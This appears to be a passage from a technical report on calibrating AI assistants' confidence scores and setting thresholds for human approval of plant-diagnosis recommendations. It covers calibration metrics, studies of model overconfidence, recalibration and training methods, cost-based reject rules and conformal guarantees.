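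Agreement and entropy both measure how stable an answer is. If wear is the usual explanation, all ten answers may give wear as the cause, producing an agreement score of 1 and an entropy of 0. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can repeat the same wrong output with high certainty, and that entropy does not reveal the error when this happens.

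A second model can act as a judge and rate the first model's answer. The rating depends on how sound the explanation looks, so it helps against careless reasoning but less against plausible errors of a kind both models tend to make. In one such test by Michael and colleagues, models rated prepared answers, about half of them deliberately hallucinated, and the ratings were too high on average.

Finally, engineers can train a separate program on past answers that experts have marked as right or wrong. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) compares such programs with general language models at finding errors in medical scan reports. The trained programs with six or more layers predicted error probabilities that differed from the actual frequency by about 3 percentage points on average. A smaller program with four layers was off by 16.5 points. Almost all of the language models'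 scores were near 0 or 1. A trained program learns whatever separates right answers from wrong ones in its examples, so its quality depends on having enough examples with known outcomes.

### Calibration and ranking ability

A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so about 90% of the recommendations scored 0.9 should be correct. A score ranks well if correct recommendations tend to score higher than incorrect ones, whatever the absolute values. A score can have either property without the other.

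The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts N recommendations into bands by score, for example 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1, and compares the average score in each band with the share that turned out right. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number n of recommendations in each band:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |share right − average score|

The result depends somewhat on how the analyst draws the bands. The Brier score avoids them. It is the mean squared difference between each score p and its outcome y, which is 1 for a right recommendation and 0 for a wrong one:

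Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better for both measures. A system that always gives a confidence of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

For ranking ability, the standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right recommendation has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

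AUROC = P(right scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means none. Below 0.5, wrong recommendations tend to score higher than right ones.

Two invented assistants show how far the measures can diverge. Each makes ten recommendations, of which seven are right and three are wrong.

| | Score when right | Score when wrong | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
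| Assistant A | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 1.0 |
| Assistant B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |

Assistant A's average score is 0.978, although only 70% of its recommendations are right. At a threshold of 0.8, all three errors pass. But it scores every correct recommendation higher than every wrong one, and a threshold of 0.97 would block only the errors. Assistant B is perfectly calibrated, but it gives all ten recommendations the same score, so any threshold either passes them all or blocks them all. It still has a better ECE and Brier score than Assistant A.

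Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it does not show whether the scores themselves mean anything. That understates its value to a plant with a threshold, because the ranking it measures determines how well any threshold can separate errors from sound advice. Buyers also need a calibration figure from the vendor, since calibration determines whether 0.8 means what the person who chose it had in mind.

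### How accurate stated confidence is

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance and tested eleven models on six sets of questions. The sets covered true-or-false trivia, school science, logic puzzles from a law school admission test, reading comprehension, the prepared answers mentioned above, and estimates of how long people live. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their top answer and were right 79% of the time.

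The average obscures the hard-easy effect, which psychologists also find in people. Confidence falls as questions get harder, but not as fast as accuracy does. The effect is clearest in the lifespan questions, because official life tables give the true probability of each answer. When the estimate had to be within one year of a person's age at death, the models stated 34.2% confidence, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they were too cautious, stating 80.5% confidence when the true probability was 92.0%.

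The gap was much smaller for the five models marketed as reasoning models. On the lifespan questions, their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models. Newer models have since replaced all eleven. If the hard-easy effect carries over to industrial plants, an assistant's scores will look reasonable on routine faults but be too high on unusual ones, where operators most need a warning.

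ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. A quarter of the questions tested spatial reasoning and another quarter precise calculation. The remaining half asked for particular words in well-known books, or for facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A model that guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875.

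Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both with a Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367, behind models from Google's previous generation. The comparison with people rests on a single person, and a Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right. Still, the range is wide enough to matter, since two assistants built on models from the same company and generation can differ more than threefold.

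Research mathematics is a much harder test. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems from geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. The model gave a probability for each problem and then tried to solve them. The team excluded 13 problems, mostly because someone had already solved them or the problem statement was faulty, which left 87.

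| Stated probability | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0 |

The stated probabilities averaged 0.617, which implied about 54 solutions. The model found nine, a remarkable mathematical result, but its forecasts were very poor. The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score 0.351, worse than stating 0.5 for every problem. The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 24% of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or higher and 7% of the rest. This pattern is a milder version of Assistant A's.

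There were only nine successes, so a few different outcomes would change the AUROC noticeably. The model also chose the problems itself and kept none that it rated below 0.5. It was predicting whether it would succeed, whereas an assistant in a plant rates a diagnosis it has already made. The experiment still shows that a very capable model can be poorly calibrated.

### Scores that bunch near the top

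A threshold can sort recommendations only if their scores differ. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven small models 524 trivia questions and had them state their confidence as a percentage. On average, the models gave 91.7% of their answers a confidence of 95 or more, although they got between a quarter and two fifths of the questions wrong. Two models never gave a score below 50. One of the seven was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which answers operators' questions at the VivaWild plant.

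AUROC for these models ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, and any ranking came from the few answers scored below the ceiling. Cacioli argues that this is worse than poor calibration, because no later adjustment can separate a right answer from a wrong one if both get 95. A scale of ten verbal classes did not help, because most of the models then stopped answering the questions properly. Cacioli used one simple prompt for the percentages and always took the model's most probable output, so a more elaborate prompt might produce more varied scores.

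Larger models also give most of their answers one of a few scores, but this reduces the scores' usefulness less than it does for smaller models. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. For every model, the three most frequent scores covered more than 78% of the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of its answers, and 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95 and was right in 85% of those cases. Even so, GPT-5.2 reached an AUROC of 0.88 and Gemini 0.79, so the answers with lower scores contained many of the errors. Changing the prompt to ask for a number from 0 to 20, instead of the usual 0 to 100, separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better.

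Part of the bunching comes from instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the stated scores of instruction-tuned models had an average ECE of 0.287, compared with 0.191 for the same kinds of model without that training. The reward for confident guessing probably contributes too.

### What the stated number tracks

A model's stated confidence might also measure how committed it is to an answer, rather than the chance that the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this idea with an experiment borrowed from research on animal decisions. A model answered a multiple-choice question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to send it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Kumaran then checked whether the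 earlier rating better predicted the truth of the answer or the later choice.

In four models that answered without lengthy reasoning, stated ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones poorly, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.68. In nearly every comparison, they predicted the model's later choice better than they predicted correctness. Token probabilities, which Kumaran took from the answer letter alone, reached AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 for correctness. In four reasoning models, stated ratings also predicted the later choice better than correctness. A stated 0.9 is therefore better evidence that the model will stick to its answer than that the answer is right. In the pump incident, an assistant that presents wear as fact would probably also give that conclusion a high score.

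These results do not show that token probabilities are always the better source. Michael and colleagues found that stated scores and token probabilities were about equally well calibrated in the three models where they could compare them, with the stated scores slightly ahead. However, their models reasoned before answering, which distorts token probabilities, and their study measured calibration, whereas Kumaran measured ranking.

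Ranking ability also varies widely between models and tasks. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, gave 20 models 524 tasks and asked them after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. Most had an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.72. DeepSeek-R1's was 0.03, because 98.6% of the answers it withdrew were right, compared with 25.3% of those it kept. A threshold on this signal would pass errors and hold back sound advice. Reversing the signal would make it excellent, but an engineer would have to test the model to know that. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overall AUROC, 0.717, but it scored 0.97 on one group of tasks and 0.49 on another, so a good result in one domain is weak evidence of a good result in another.

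Buyers cannot look up calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The documents for each model included results on dozens of benchmarks but none on calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 report had included calibration results, but later releases did not. The review is an illustration rather than a full survey, and it does not cover the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

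### Repairing scores with labelled cases

If a score is too high but ranks well, engineers can correct it afterwards. The most common method is temperature scaling. Before a model turns its raw outputs z into probabilities, the software divides them by a number T, the temperature:

p = softmax(z / T)

Softmax converts a model's raw outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. Dividing those outputs by a temperature, T, above 1 before applying softmax makes the probabilities less extreme. With two candidate diagnoses and T = 2, this takes the square root of the odds. A score of 0.98 (odds of 49 to 1) becomes 0.875 (7 to 1), and a score of 0.90 (9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (3 to 1), so the order of the scores stays the same.

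*A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025) applies the method to machine faults. The system outputs a label such as "bearing damage" with a probability. Its designers choose the T that makes the probabilities fit the known outcomes of a validation set, then check the result on a separate test set. The calibrated probability applies only to the label, so it does not cover the claims in any explanation a language model then writes.

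Temperature scaling needs the model's raw outputs, which many commercial services do not supply. Other methods work on the finished score. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to outcomes, and histogram binning, which replaces every score in a band with the share of past cases in that band that were right. In the tests by Dai and Wang, binning would turn Gemini's score of 100 into 0.79. The new score would match how often those answers were right, but more than two thirds of the answers would still share it. With a threshold of 0.8, all of them would now need human approval.

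If past cases show that the invented Assistant A's recommendations at 0.95 are wrong, binning with narrow bands can map 0.95 to a value near 0. Temperature scaling could not do this, because with two possible answers it never moves the favoured one below 0.5. No method can help Assistant B, also invented, because it gives every case the same score.

All of these methods need many labelled cases, meaning past recommendations that someone has checked against what was actually wrong. Suppose a plant has 100 checked recommendations with scores around 0.9, and 90 were right. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points, so the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 84% to 96%. The plant needs another hundred checked recommendations for scores around 0.6, which may be rarer. It also needs to repeat the checking after changing the model or the prompt, and the correction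 holds only while new cases resemble the old ones.

### Training a model to give better scores

Developers can also train the model to state better numbers. One method, RLCR, rewards each answer according to

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 with the same confidence but only −0.01 if the model stated 0.1. The squared term is the Brier penalty, so the model can expect the highest reward when its confidence matches its real chance of being right.

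Training a model to give calibrated confidence scores is harder when its scores cluster around a few values. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, prove that the training signal for a confidence value weakens as the model becomes less likely to produce that value. A model that nearly always writes 0.95 rarely writes 0.3, so training does little to teach it when 0.3 would be right.

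The team therefore added a preparatory stage, CalibSFT. The untrained model answers each training question 50 times. Each response then gets a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and the response's score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 responses are right, the target is 0.8 for the right ones and 0.3 for the wrong ones. The team trains the model on equal numbers of examples for each target value before starting RLCR. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, which the team trained on mathematics and tested on eight mathematical and eight non-mathematical benchmarks.

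| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Calibration improved greatly, and part of the gain carried over to unfamiliar questions. The ranking, which a threshold depends on, improved much less on those questions. The method also requires access to the model's weights and many questions whose answers a program can check. A plant would have to rely on the model's developer to do the training, and the developer would have to use questions closer to plant diagnosis than to mathematics.

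Another approach trains the model to decline when it is unsure, instead of using a score. Models do not do this well without such training. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that as the penalty for wrong answers rose, the models' stated confidence and its calibration stayed the same, and the models failed to use that confidence to decide when to abstain. This is a reason to have ordinary software compare the score with the threshold instead of relying on the model to abstain.

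He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a model to follow an accuracy target stated in the prompt. The reward penalizes wrong answers according to that target, using the rule of Kalai and colleagues. Earlier attempts had failed because the training procedure rescaled the rewards, which removed most of the difference between targets. With that corrected, a small Qwen model declined more questions as the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, going from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, nine points short of the highest target.

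### From quiz questions to plant diagnoses

Nearly all the figures so far come from questions with a short answer that a program can mark. A recommendation in a plant is harder to mark. "The pump is worn; take it out of service" contains a diagnosis and an action, and a confidence score of 0.9 could refer to either. A crew may have to open the machine to find the right answer, and may never find it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider free text like this an open problem because there is no agreed definition of confidence or correctness for it.

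The closest experiment to a plant diagnosis uses a simulated espresso machine. In *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?*, McCabe, Lukens and Huang (2026) gave twelve models the readings of eight sensors and asked which of nine faults the machine had. After a wrong guess, the model could take an action, read one sensor again and guess again, for up to ten turns. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the fault on its first attempt in 61.1% of cases. The hardest fault to identify was limescale in the brewing circuit, which raises resistance and lowers flow, like the blockage in the pump incident. The models needed an average of 4.2 attempts to find it, compared with five for guessing at random without repeating a fault.

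McCabe and colleagues calculated the entropy of the models' first diagnoses over repeated runs rather than asking the models to state their confidence. The models took an average of 2.5 turns to find the fault when entropy was low and 4.9 when it was high. Entropy also predicted which runs would end without a diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.821. This result is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well the method works, because almost all the failed runs came from the three weakest models. Entropy may partly have separated weak models from strong ones, whereas a plant runs a single model and needs to separate its good answers from its bad ones.

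In the same experiment, a second model, GPT-4.1, acted as judge and rated the soundness of each explanation from 0 to 100. Its ratings were over 24% higher on average for successful turns than for unsuccessful ones. When the three weakest models had to revise their diagnosis in response to the judge before submitting it, two of them got significantly more first diagnoses right.

Most studies of larger processes report only accuracy. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) tested seven current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used for decades. The models assigned each of 150 runs to one of six classes and were right in 64.67% of cases. Kim had them return only the class, so there are no confidence scores to compare with the outcomes. Well-calibrated scores would have averaged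 about 0.65. If the models had given the scores of 0.90 or 0.95 that are common on quiz questions, they would have been overconfident by 25 to 30 percentage points, and a threshold of 0.8 would have stopped few of the errors.

Research on machine faults has a similar gap. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) notes that engineers widely consider calibration necessary for use in safety-critical settings, but that few studies measure whether the statements in a generated fault report are faithful to the evidence.

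*Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes a trial at Westermo, a maker of industrial network equipment, where language-model agents looked for the causes of failed overnight tests and reported confidence values to engineers. The engineers found these values difficult to interpret, and plausible but wrong conclusions could misdirect their investigations. They found the log entries cited in the reports more useful, even when they rejected the diagnosis.

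## How a confidence threshold decides which recommendations need approval

Whoever sets the threshold decides in advance how high a confidence score must be for a recommendation to go ahead without a person's approval, so operators don't have to interpret each score.

### The reject option

Statisticians call such a rule a reject option, and it is much older than language models. Chow (1957) designed a system for recognising characters by machine and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. If a wrong reading costs much more than a rejection, the machine does better to hand a doubtful character to a person than to guess. A later rule of Chow's, from 1970, sets the limit. Suppose a rejection costs a fraction k of what an error costs, and p is the probability that the likeliest answer is right. The machine should accept the answer only if

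p > 1 − k

With k = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this example to point out that the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. Calibration therefore matters most near the threshold. If recommendations that are right 93% of the time get a score of 0.99, the error doesn't change the decision at a threshold of 0.8, but at a threshold of 0.95 it lets them skip the human approval they should have needed.

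Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of recommendations that pass without mandatory approval. It should also lower the selective risk, the error rate among those that pass, but only if the confidence score tends to be higher for correct recommendations than for incorrect ones. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model in several ways. When training rewarded only correct answers, the model was right on 52.6% of the most confident tenth of its answers to unfamiliar kinds of question, and on 53.1% of the most confident half. With a score like that, raising the threshold sends more recommendations to approvers without lowering the error rate among the rest.

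The same experiment compared RLCR, which rewards calibrated confidence, with a method that rewards good ranking. On questions like those in training, RLCR had a lower expected calibration error (0.05 against 0.24). But of the most confident tenth of its answers, 53.5% were correct, compared with 66.0% for the ranking method.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes three ways to choose a point on this trade-off. The cost-based model assigns penalties to errors and rejections, as Chow did. The bounded-improvement model fixes the highest acceptable selective risk and then passes as many cases as it can. The bounded-coverage model fixes the share of cases that must pass and then minimizes selective risk. A plant whose engineers can review only 150 recommendations a month is in this last situation, even if nobody planned it.

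### Weighing a review against a mistake

Chow's rule charges a fixed price for a rejection, as if the person who handles it always got it right. Approvers in a plant miss some errors, so the rule needs their catch rate. Let r be the cost of one review, L the loss from a wrong action, c the catch rate, and p the probability that the recommendation is right. If the recommendation passes, the expected cost is

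(1 − p)L

If a person reviews it, the plant pays for the review and still suffers the errors that the person misses:

r + (1 − p)(1 − c)L

Passing is cheaper when the first expression is smaller than the second, which simplifies to

p > 1 − r/(cL)

If approvers catch every error, c is 1 and this is Chow's rule with k = r/L. The table shows the resulting thresholds for a $50 review.

| Loss from a wrong action | c = 0.3 | c = 0.7 | c = 1 |
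|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | never review | 0.286 | 0.500 |
| $1,000 | 0.833 | 0.929 | 0.950 |
| $20,000 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

At a catch rate of 0.7, the threshold is 0.929 for a $1,000 mistake and 0.996 for a $20,000 one, so one threshold cannot suit all actions. Suppose the assistant in the pump incident scores its wear diagnosis at 0.9 and makes two proposals based on it: take the pump out of service, which costs $20,000 if the diagnosis is wrong, and send someone to read the suction gauge, which costs $100. With a general threshold of 0.8, neither action needs approval. Under the cost rule, only the shutdown does.

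The confidence threshold can vary between recommendations. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that varies from case to case, which gives each case its own threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class, because Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. For instance, an assistant that diagnoses wear too readily could need a higher threshold for wear than for blockages.

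### What the cost rule leaves out

Reviews take time, and the plant may keep losing money while it waits. Approvers also reject some good advice. Both can go into the formula. Let d be the cost of the delay, f the share of right recommendations that the approver wrongly rejects, and G the loss from each such rejection. A recommendation should then pass if

p > (cL − r − d) / (cL + fG)

With L = $1,000 and c = 0.7 as before, the threshold falls from 0.929 to 0.875 if the delay costs $20, the wrongful rejection rate is 5% and each wrongful rejection costs $400. Including these costs always lowers the threshold, because they make review more expensive.

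*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) recommends the same comparison for any kind of check and illustrates it with an older experiment in which GPT-4 judged 100 plans for rearranging blocks. GPT-4 caught seven of the 45 invalid plans, a catch rate of 16%, and wrongly rejected one of the 55 valid ones. If each check cost $50, the plant would pay $5,000 to stop seven bad plans. The checks would be worth paying for only if a bad plan cost more than about $714, and the loss of the good plan would raise that figure.

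The formula also sets a lower threshold when the approver is worse at catching mistakes. For a $1,000 mistake, the threshold is 0.929 at a catch rate of 0.7, 0.833 at 0.3, and zero at 0.05, where a review costs exactly as much as it saves. The arithmetic is correct, since there is no point in paying for reviews that catch nothing. But the rule compares only two options, passing the recommendation or sending it to this approver, so a lower threshold doesn't mean the advice is safer. If the threshold is low because the approver catches few mistakes, the plant should improve the review, find another check, or not act on the advice.

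The rule also assumes that the catch rate, c, does not depend on how many recommendations arrive or on their scores. An approver facing a long queue of mostly correct advice may well become less attentive. Raising the threshold would then lower c and change the calculated optimum.

### A month of 1,000 recommendations

Errors can get through even when everything works as intended. In an invented example, an assistant makes 1,000 recommendations in a month with perfectly calibrated scores. The threshold is 0.95, and approvers catch 70% of the errors they see.

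| Score | Recommendations | Wrong | Route | Wrong ones that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 600 | 12 | pass | 12 |
| 0.90 | 250 | 25 | approval | 7.5 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 30 | approval | 9 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 25 | approval | 7.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 92 | | 36 |

Coverage is 60% and the selective risk is 2%. Of the 92 wrong recommendations, 80 go to approval, where people catch 56 and miss 24. The other 12 pass without approval, so 36 get through in total. These figures are averages. The number of errors among the 600 that pass has a standard deviation of 3.4, so a plant could have five in one month and nineteen in another without anything having changed.

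People approve two thirds of the 36 errors that get through. Raising the threshold until people review every recommendation would reduce the total to about 28 but add 600 reviews. Raising the reviewers' catch rate from 0.7 to 0.9 at the original threshold would reduce it to 20 without adding any reviews.

Comparing costs gives the same result as the formula. The 400 reviews cost $20,000 and prevent 56 errors, which avoids $56,000 in losses even at $1,000 per error. Reviewing the other 600 would cost $30,000 and prevent 8.4 errors. That would avoid $8,400 in losses if each error costs $1,000, and $168,000 if each costs $20,000.

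How few recommendations could a plant hold back and still keep the selective risk at 2%? *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves a lower limit that applies to any method. If a share μ of all outputs is wrong and the plant tolerates a share α among those that pass, it must hold back at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

The best possible confidence score would withhold only wrong outputs, and the formula gives the share of outputs that must then be withheld to meet a target error rate. In the paper's example, a language model that labels names in text is wrong 24% of the time, so it must withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs to bring the error rate among the rest down to 10%. A smaller model with an error rate of 42% must withhold at least 35.6% to meet the same target.

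For the invented month, even a perfect ranking would require holding back at least 7.3% of recommendations, or 74. The threshold held back 400 to reach the same selective risk because the ranking was imperfect. The minimum is much higher for less accurate assistants. The models that Kim tested on the simulated chemical plant were wrong in about 35% of runs. To cut the error rate among passed diagnoses to 5%, a plant using them would have to send at least 32% of diagnoses to people, even with a score that ranked every right diagnosis above every wrong one.

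### Choosing a threshold from past cases

The cost rule works only if the score is a true probability, and few scores are. A plant can instead use its labelled cases to choose a threshold that would have kept errors within a limit. The obvious way is to sort the cases by score and take the lowest threshold at which no more than, say, 2% of the passed cases are wrong.

*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows how choosing a threshold from a sample can fail. Suppose a running total down the sorted list falls by 0.02 for each right recommendation and rises by 0.98 for each wrong one. The sample meets the 2% error target wherever the total is zero or less. Because the total moves up and down and the procedure picks the last point that meets the target, it tends to stop after a lucky stretch.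 The paper gives an exact example in which a published rule of this type exceeds its target on new cases, even though the rule requires a small safety margin. The paper's own method starts from a stricter threshold that separate data have shown to be safe, and lowers it by only a limited number of steps. When the starting threshold is only just safe, the method can hardly lower it.

Luo and colleagues chose confidence thresholds on 1,272 medical examination questions so that at least 75% of the answers that passed would be right, then applied them to 1,273 further questions. For the RLCR model, 81.0% of passing answers were right on the first set (17 of 21), but 72.2% were right on the second (13 of 18), which is below the target. Far too few answers passed to tell an accuracy of 75% from 65% or 85%.

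Better procedures account for this uncertainty. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), an engineer sets a target error rate, a tolerance and a confidence level, and an algorithm picks the threshold from labelled prompts. Over 100 repetitions with fresh calibration cases, the observed error rate stayed close to the target. The threshold applies to each claim separately, and the system makes a claim below it less specific instead of holding it for approval. For example, "the pump is worn" might become "something is reducing the flow", and an operator could then look for the cause.

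### Conformal prediction and robots that ask

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that attaches an error guarantee to almost any score, calibrated or not, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used it to decide when a robot should consult a person. For example, if a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter, it should ask which one.

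In the KnowNo system, the language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, that the right step is not on the list. Each option's score is the probability the model assigns to it. To set the threshold, KnowNo's developers collected 400 scenarios with known answers and recorded the score the model gave the right option in each. For a success rate of 90%, the threshold is the 361st highest of these scores, because 0.9 × 401, rounded up, is 361. In a new scenario, the software keeps every option that scores at least that much. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks for help.

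If the new scenario comes from the same source as the other 400, the score of its right option is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. This guarantees at least a 361/401 chance, or just over 90%, that the score is among the first 361. A robot, like a plant, has only one set of past cases, which might be unrepresentative by chance, so Ren and colleagues tightened the cut-off until the guarantee would hold for 99% of possible sets.

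Suppose the cut-off for the pump is 0.2. If the assistant scores wear at 0.65, a downstream blockage at 0.25 and a plugged suction line at 0.10, it keeps the first two and asks a person. If it instead scores wear at 0.90, it keeps only wear and goes ahead with the wrong diagnosis. The guarantee allows this in up to a tenth of all cases.

KnowNo needed 10 to 24% less human help than the methods its designers compared it with. A plant manager could easily misread its guarantee, which applies to all scenarios together, not separately to those in which the robot acts alone. If the robot acts alone half the time, the failures may all fall in that half, where the failure rate could reach 20%. The proof also assumes that the person always picks the right option if it is on the list and stops the robot if it is not, which in a control room would mean that the operator catches every wrong recommendation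 (a catch rate of 1).

A sequence of actions needs extra care because an early mistake changes the model's later inputs. Ren and colleagues treat the whole sequence as one case and give it the lowest score that any of its correct steps received. Software that handles an abnormal situation in several steps would need the same treatment.

*Pause and Reflect* (2026) guarantees a limit on how often a model gives a confident wrong answer, but notes that the limit holds on average over calibration sets and new cases, and that a system that never answers satisfies it. A guaranteed error rate is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't also know the coverage, which is the share of cases the system answers.

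### A threshold for consistency

A more recent system uses a threshold on agreement. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, built an assistant that plans the recovery of a computer network after an attack. At each stage the language model suggests three actions and predicts how many further steps recovery will take after each. The score measures how close the predictions T are to their average T̄:

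λ = exp(−(0.9/3) Σ (T − T̄)²)

Three identical predictions give a score of 1, and the threshold is 0.9. Predictions of 5, 5 and 6 steps score 0.82, so if the model predicts whole numbers, all three have to agree. When the score is too low, the system tests the most promising action on a digital twin (a simulated copy of the network) or asks an expert, then gives the result to the model and lets it try again.

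The team calls an action hallucinated if it does not shorten the expected recovery, so the term includes steps that are reasonable but useless. To set the threshold, the team collected 100 cases in which the chosen action was hallucinated and picked a score that 96 of them did not exceed. By the same counting argument as in KnowNo, a new hallucinated action then has at most a 5% chance of getting through without human approval.

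The 5% is the share of hallucinated actions that pass, not the share of passed actions that are hallucinated. The second share can be very different because it also depends on how many correct recommendations pass. In the invented month, 5% of the 92 wrong recommendations would be between four and five. These would make up less than 1% of what passes if 600 correct recommendations also passed, but more than 8% if only 50 did. The guarantee also covers only a single attempt. If a model makes three wrong suggestions in a row, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 15%, and after feedback its suggestions may no longer resemble the calibration cases.

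In tests on 25 incidents, removing the threshold raised the average share of hallucinated actions from 2% to 6%. With the threshold, the system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests (1.13) were unnecessary. This may be less acceptable when a tired engineer has to answer the requests than when a simulation does.

### What the guarantees assume

KnowNo and the security planner both assume that past and new cases are independent draws from the same source. Ordinary events in a plant can break this assumption. One blocked filter can set off forty recommendations in an afternoon, which are closer to one independent case than to forty. A new pump, a changed recipe or an update to the language model can make last year's cases a poor guide. The threshold will also be too low if the maintenance log records lucky guesses as successes.

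If plant staff check only the recommendations below the confidence threshold, nobody notices when the ones above it get worse. Samani and Atkeson therefore advise checking a random sample of contributions even when the estimated error rate is low.

The number of labelled cases limits how low an error rate a plant can claim. Suppose a plant checks 600 recommendations that passed the threshold and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 0.5%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, since 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The result therefore supports only the claim that the error rate is below about 0.5%, with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, n cases without an error support a rate below 3/n at that confidence level.

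The $20,000 action needs a probability above 0.996, which means an error rate below 0.36%. To show that a group of recommendations meets this, the plant needs about 840 checked cases with no errors, or about 1,330 with one error. Costly actions tend to be rare, so a plant could take years to collect that many cases. For such actions, the simplest way to apply the cost rule is to send every recommendation to a person.

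### An industrial design that compares two diagnoses

*A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* builds its threshold around a second opinion. A naive Bayes classifier, which is a simple probabilistic model, first diagnoses a rotating machine from its vibration signal. The language model Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which can also process images, receives this diagnosis with the measured features and charts of the signal, and gives its own. Its confidence is the share of repeated answers that agree. The system then applies a threshold θ and a required lead Δ:

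- If the two diagnoses agree, the diagnosis passes when the higher of the two scores is at least θ.
- If they differ, the language model's diagnosis passes when its score is at least θ and exceeds the classifier's score by at least Δ.
- In all other cases the system abstains, and a person reviews the case or collects more data.

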